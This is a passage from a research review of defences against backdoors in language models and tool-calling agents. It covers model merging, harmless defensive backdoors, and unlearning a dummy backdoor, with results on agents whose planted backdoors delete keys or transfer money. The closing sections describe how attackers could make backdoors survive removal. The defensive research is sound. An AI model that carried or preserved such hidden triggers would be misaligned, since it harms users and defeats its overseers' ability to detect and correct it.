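Here θ stands for a model's weights, φ is the angle between the suspect and clean models' weights, and t sets how much the clean model contributes. When φ is small, the merged weights are close to a weighted average, (1 − t)θ_suspect + tθ_clean. Both models have learned the task, but only the suspect has learned the backdoor, so merging should weaken the backdoor more than the task.

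Lethe also picks out keywords in each prompt and adds their dictionary definitions, which are meant to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. In one example, a backdoored model explained which cars are easiest to steal. It still answered after merging alone, but the merged model refused when Lethe added definitions of "car" and "steal".

The table shows some of the results for models with seven billion parameters. The clean score is accuracy for film reviews, answer quality for chat, and the share of problems solved for programming.

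| Attack and task | Model | ASR before and after | Clean score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several trigger words, film reviews | Llama 2 | 100% → 6.6% | 91.4% → 93.9% |
| Backdoor edited into the weights, film reviews | Llama 2 | 100% → 1.6% | 71.8% → 82.0% |
| Trigger spread over a conversation, chat | Llama 2 | 38% → 8% | 95% → 94% |
| Trigger spread over a conversation, chat | DeepSeek-R1 | 75% → 16% | 74% → 85% |
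| Extra line of code, programming | Llama 2 | 29% → 4% | 12.8% → 11.6% |

Clean scores sometimes rose, perhaps because the clean copy had learned the task better than the suspect model. But for another chat attack on DeepSeek-R1, the clean score fell from 93% to 79%, although that attack had worked only 5% of the time without a defence.

Merging accounts for most of the drop in attack success rate (ASR). In one test on Llama 2, where the attack had always succeeded, merging alone reduced the ASR to 12.9%, definitions alone to 98.2%, and the two together to 3.1%. Training the clean copy took about 20 to 35 minutes.

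Chen and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who subtracts a clean model's weights from the backdoored model's in advance, so that merging partly restores what the attacker removed. Against this attacker, the ASR after Lethe was 9% to 15% across five models. For Llama 2, it rose from 3.1% to 15.3%, so the subtraction helped the attacker but did not defeat the defence.

The method depends on the original model being clean. If it already has the backdoor, the copy will have it too, and merging the two won't dilute it. CleanGen has the same problem when its reference model shares the suspect model's backdoor.

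### Adding a harmless backdoor

A defender can also use a backdoor as a defence. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *P2P*, add one to training data that may already contain poison. For a task with n possible labels, they choose 20% to 30% of the examples, add a known prompt to each, and replace label i with a new label:

h(i) = i + n

If "negative" is 0 and "positive" is 1, the new labels are 2 and 3. After training, the defender adds the prompt to every input and accepts only the new labels. An attacker's trigger might still push the model towards the original "negative" label, but the defender rejects that answer. For tasks such as mathematics, where the model writes free text, the defender adds a fixed prefix to the answers instead.

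Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models on data with a poison rate of 2% for most attacks. P2P reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from at least 97% to between 0.3% and 20% on two review datasets, and from 92–99% to at most 2% on news classification. In mathematics tests on Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, it reduced the ASR from 85–94% to less than 1%. Clean accuracy changed by less than four percentage points in these tests.

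P2P requires control of training, so it cannot repair a downloaded model. It also leaves its own backdoor in the weights, and the attacker's may remain there too. The protection depends on adding the prompt to every input, so another user who runs the model without the prompt may be exposed.

### Installing a backdoor and then unlearning it

A defensive backdoor goes further because the defender unlearns it after installing it. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, looked for a reason why unlearning a known backdoor might remove an unknown one. They measured how each trigger t changes a model's activations h at a given layer:

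change(t) = average over prompts x of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

They then compared the changes caused by different triggers that all made the model comply with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the changes from two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different types, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8. The backdoors therefore seem to suppress refusals partly through the same mechanism.

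Similar outputs could also produce similar activations, so the researchers compared the triggers with a jailbreak string that needs no backdoor. Even when the answers were nearly the same, the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak. The comparison used only 16 prompts. It also gives some reason to doubt that the strings DeCNIP finds always work the same way as the planted trigger.

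To repair a finished model, Iwahana and colleagues first fine-tune it on 200 examples that pair a known trigger, "BadMagic", with harmful answers. They include another 200 harmful requests without the trigger, each paired with a refusal, so that the model keeps refusing in general. They then fine-tune it on 200 new examples that pair "BadMagic" with refusals. Both steps together took less than nine minutes on one GPU.

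The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of the unknown trigger. The last column gives a general conversation score out of 10, averaged over the three triggers.

| Model | Random string | Shakespearean style | Grammatical pattern | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 1% | 93% → 7% | 78% → 2% | 5.2 → 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85% → 1% | 88% → 3% | 75% → 1% | 5.1 → 5.2 |
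| Mistral 7B | 78% → 0% | 87% → 1% | 55% → 0% | 4.6 → 4.1 |

Fine-tuning Llama on refusals alone left the ASR at 58%, 88% and 24% for the same three triggers. The defensive backdoor therefore did more than add refusal training. The method also worked when the researchers planted three unknown backdoors in one model, though in that test they added the defensive backdoor during the original training.

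The defender has to know what kind of payload to expect. When the defensive backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one disabled refusals, unlearning the defensive backdoor left the unknown one with an attack success rate of 48% to 84%. A defender could install several defensive backdoors with different payloads, but the possible payloads are unlimited. Iwahana and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, who might design a trigger that changes the activations in an unusual way.

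### The test on agents

Huang and colleagues tried the same approach on tool-calling agents, using Qwen3-8B and the AgentDyn benchmark, which simulates everyday, office and banking tasks. Their seven payloads included deleting a folder of access keys, emailing an outsider, changing a password and transferring money. When a trigger was present, the agent wrote a set phrase such as "Magic location detected!", carried out the payload, and returned to the user's task.

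In each experiment, the researchers first installed an original backdoor, A. They then fine-tuned the model to install a defensive backdoor, B, with a different trigger and payload, since a defender would not know the attacker's. They excluded 13 pairs that shared a trigger or payload, which left 115 experiments. The table shows what happened to A after they installed B, before any unlearning.

| Outcome | Experiments | Meaning |
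|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | A's payload almost never occurs, and the agent seldom announces A's trigger |
| Rerouted | 19 | A's payload almost never occurs, but the agent still announces A's trigger |
| Persisted | 15 | A's payload occurs in at least half of triggered runs |
| Partly survived | 10 | The result falls between these categories |
| B failed to install | 15 | The defensive step did not work |

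Huang and colleagues report that about 56% of the original backdoors were erased "across 115 experiments", but that figure covers only the 100 experiments in which B was successfully installed. In those, 56 of the original backdoors were erased and 44 survived. As a share of all 115 experiments, 56 is 49%. Excluding the failed installations is reasonable, because a defender knows B's trigger and can check whether it works. But a defender whose first attempt failed would have to try again, and the experiments don't show how often a second attempt would succeed.

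#### When one trigger sets off the other payload

In a rerouted backdoor, one backdoor's trigger can set off another's payload. Only 8 of the 19 rerouted backdoors did this in at least half of triggered runs. In several of the others, the agent announced the trigger and carried out neither payload.

Rerouting was more complete when A and B had the same type of trigger, such as two languages. In those pairs, A's trigger set off B's payload 58% of the time on average, compared with 23% when the types differed. No original backdoor fully persisted when the types matched. Triggers of the same type also shared an announcement, so installing B may have taught the model to follow that announcement with a new action.

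A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can find a matching type only by trying many. Choosing the payload is easier. Huang and colleagues describe the defensive payload as harmless, but in their experiments they picked it from the same list of malicious actions as the original. With a harmless payload, such as writing a fixed message, a rerouted backdoor would do little damage, but they did not test whether such a payload displaces the original as often as a malicious one.

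#### Unlearning the defensive backdoor

The next step was to fine-tune the model on examples that contained B's trigger but not its payload. With one training objective, the agent ignored the trigger and completed the user's task. With the other, it announced the trigger, declined the malicious action and then completed the task. The table shows how often A's attack success rate ended up below 5%.

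| What the agent learns to do when it sees B's trigger | Runs in which A's ASR fell below 5% |
|---|---|
| Complete the task without comment | 21 of 22 (95%) |
| Announce the trigger and decline | 14 of 18 (78%) |

Neither objective used A's trigger, so unlearning B evidently affected A as well. However, the researchers say that a disproportionate number of the original backdoors in these 40 runs had not persisted after the first step. The success rates therefore overstate the chance of removing a backdoor that had kept its full strength. A better test would include only persistent backdoors and compare unlearning B with the same amount of fine-tuning on ordinary tasks.

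B's payload almost disappeared. It never occurred in 37 of the 40 runs and occurred 1% to 2% of the time in the other three. But in the three models checked after the second kind of training, the agent still announced B's trigger every time, so a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it.

The repair had little effect on ordinary tasks. The original Qwen3-8B completed only 50% to 69% of them, depending on the type, and the repaired agents stayed in roughly that range. With the first training objective, the success rate changed by about four percentage points on average. The learning rate still has to be chosen carefully, because the researchers' default setting cut the success rate to between 0% and 4% when they installed two of seven backdoors in a separate test. Both higher and lower learning rates did much less damage.

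Unlearning a backdoor with a different payload often worked in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but largely failed in Iwahana and colleagues' chat experiments. One possible reason is that all of Huang and colleagues' backdoors followed the same pattern of an announcement, an extra tool task and a return to the user's request, while the chat payloads, an insult and a disabled refusal, have less in common.

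#### Several backdoors in one agent

An attacker can install more than one backdoor in case the defender removes the first. Huang and colleagues trained models with two, three or four backdoors and then added a defensive one. The defensive backdoor erased 28 of the 78 original backdoors (36%), compared with 56% when a model had only one original backdoor. Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or weakened.

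Unlearning the defensive backdoor then reduced the attack success rate of the original backdoors to below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. In an easier setting, where the defender knows one of the attacker's triggers, unlearning that backdoor directly also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors in the same models.

| Backdoors in each model | Models | Other backdoors cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 3 | 4 of 6 |
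| Three | 3 | 18 of 18 |
| Four | 3 | 30 of 36 |

How well unlearning one backdoor removed the others depended on which one the defender knew. Unlearning the backdoor triggered by a range of network addresses did the least to remove the others. In one model, it left a backdoor that transferred money when triggered by French with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. A defender who finds and removes one backdoor therefore can't assume that the others are gone.

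#### Traces left inside the model

To look for remnants of a removed backdoor, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into the words they make more likely. For the activations h_l at layer l, it computes

scores = U J_l h_l

where J_l measures how changes at layer l affect the last layer, on average, and U converts the last layer's activations into a score for each token. The researchers applied it at the point where the agent begins its answer.

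In a model with a network-address trigger, words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35 just before the agent transferred money. After the researchers installed and then unlearned a defensive backdoor, the agent answered the same input normally. Words for the normal answer dominated the last layers, but some trigger-related words remained among the ten most likely.

This is one example, and it is weaker evidence of hidden recognition than it looks. Before the repair, trigger-related words were also prominent in the earlier layers when the agent saw a harmless address, and only the last layer switched to a normal answer. So the remaining traces may show only that the model has kept the phrase, not that it still recognises the address. Running the repaired model on a harmless address would help distinguish these two possibilities. A more practical test would be to fine-tune the repaired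 model on new tasks and see whether the payload returns.

#### Triggers that announce themselves

Every backdoor in the study made the agent output a set phrase, which let the researchers measure whether it recognised the trigger separately from whether it acted on it. A real attacker would have reason to omit the phrase, since a defender could search the agent's output for it. The phrase may also have made the backdoors easier to remove by giving them a shared step that unlearning could disrupt. But the Kerkoporta attack usually needed a similar step, and other real attacks may too. An attacker could vary the wording, and the study doesn't show whether unlearning would then work as well.

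The triggers were also easy to place. They appeared in the system instructions, as the user's location or network address, or in the language or style of the user's request. None appeared in a web page or tool result halfway through a task. The experiments all used one model with eight billion parameters and one benchmark, and Huang and colleagues consider testing other agent frameworks the most important next step.

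#### Attackers who prepare for removal

None of the attackers in the study designed a backdoor to survive the defence, but one result suggests they could. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived the defensive step with an ASR of 54% to 77% and taught them again using trajectories from a different teacher model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the defensive step erased four of the five. Some feature of the original teacher's trajectories had made the backdoors more durable, though this finding is tentative because it rests on only five cases. An attacker could run the same comparison and publish whichever version lasts longest.

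*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) also finds that how an attacker trains a backdoor can affect whether it survives. The paper studied software-engineering agents that went through ordinary fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, neither of which aimed to remove a backdoor. An attacker who expects a defensive backdoor could go further and rehearse that defence, installing and unlearning many known backdoors while training the hidden one to survive.
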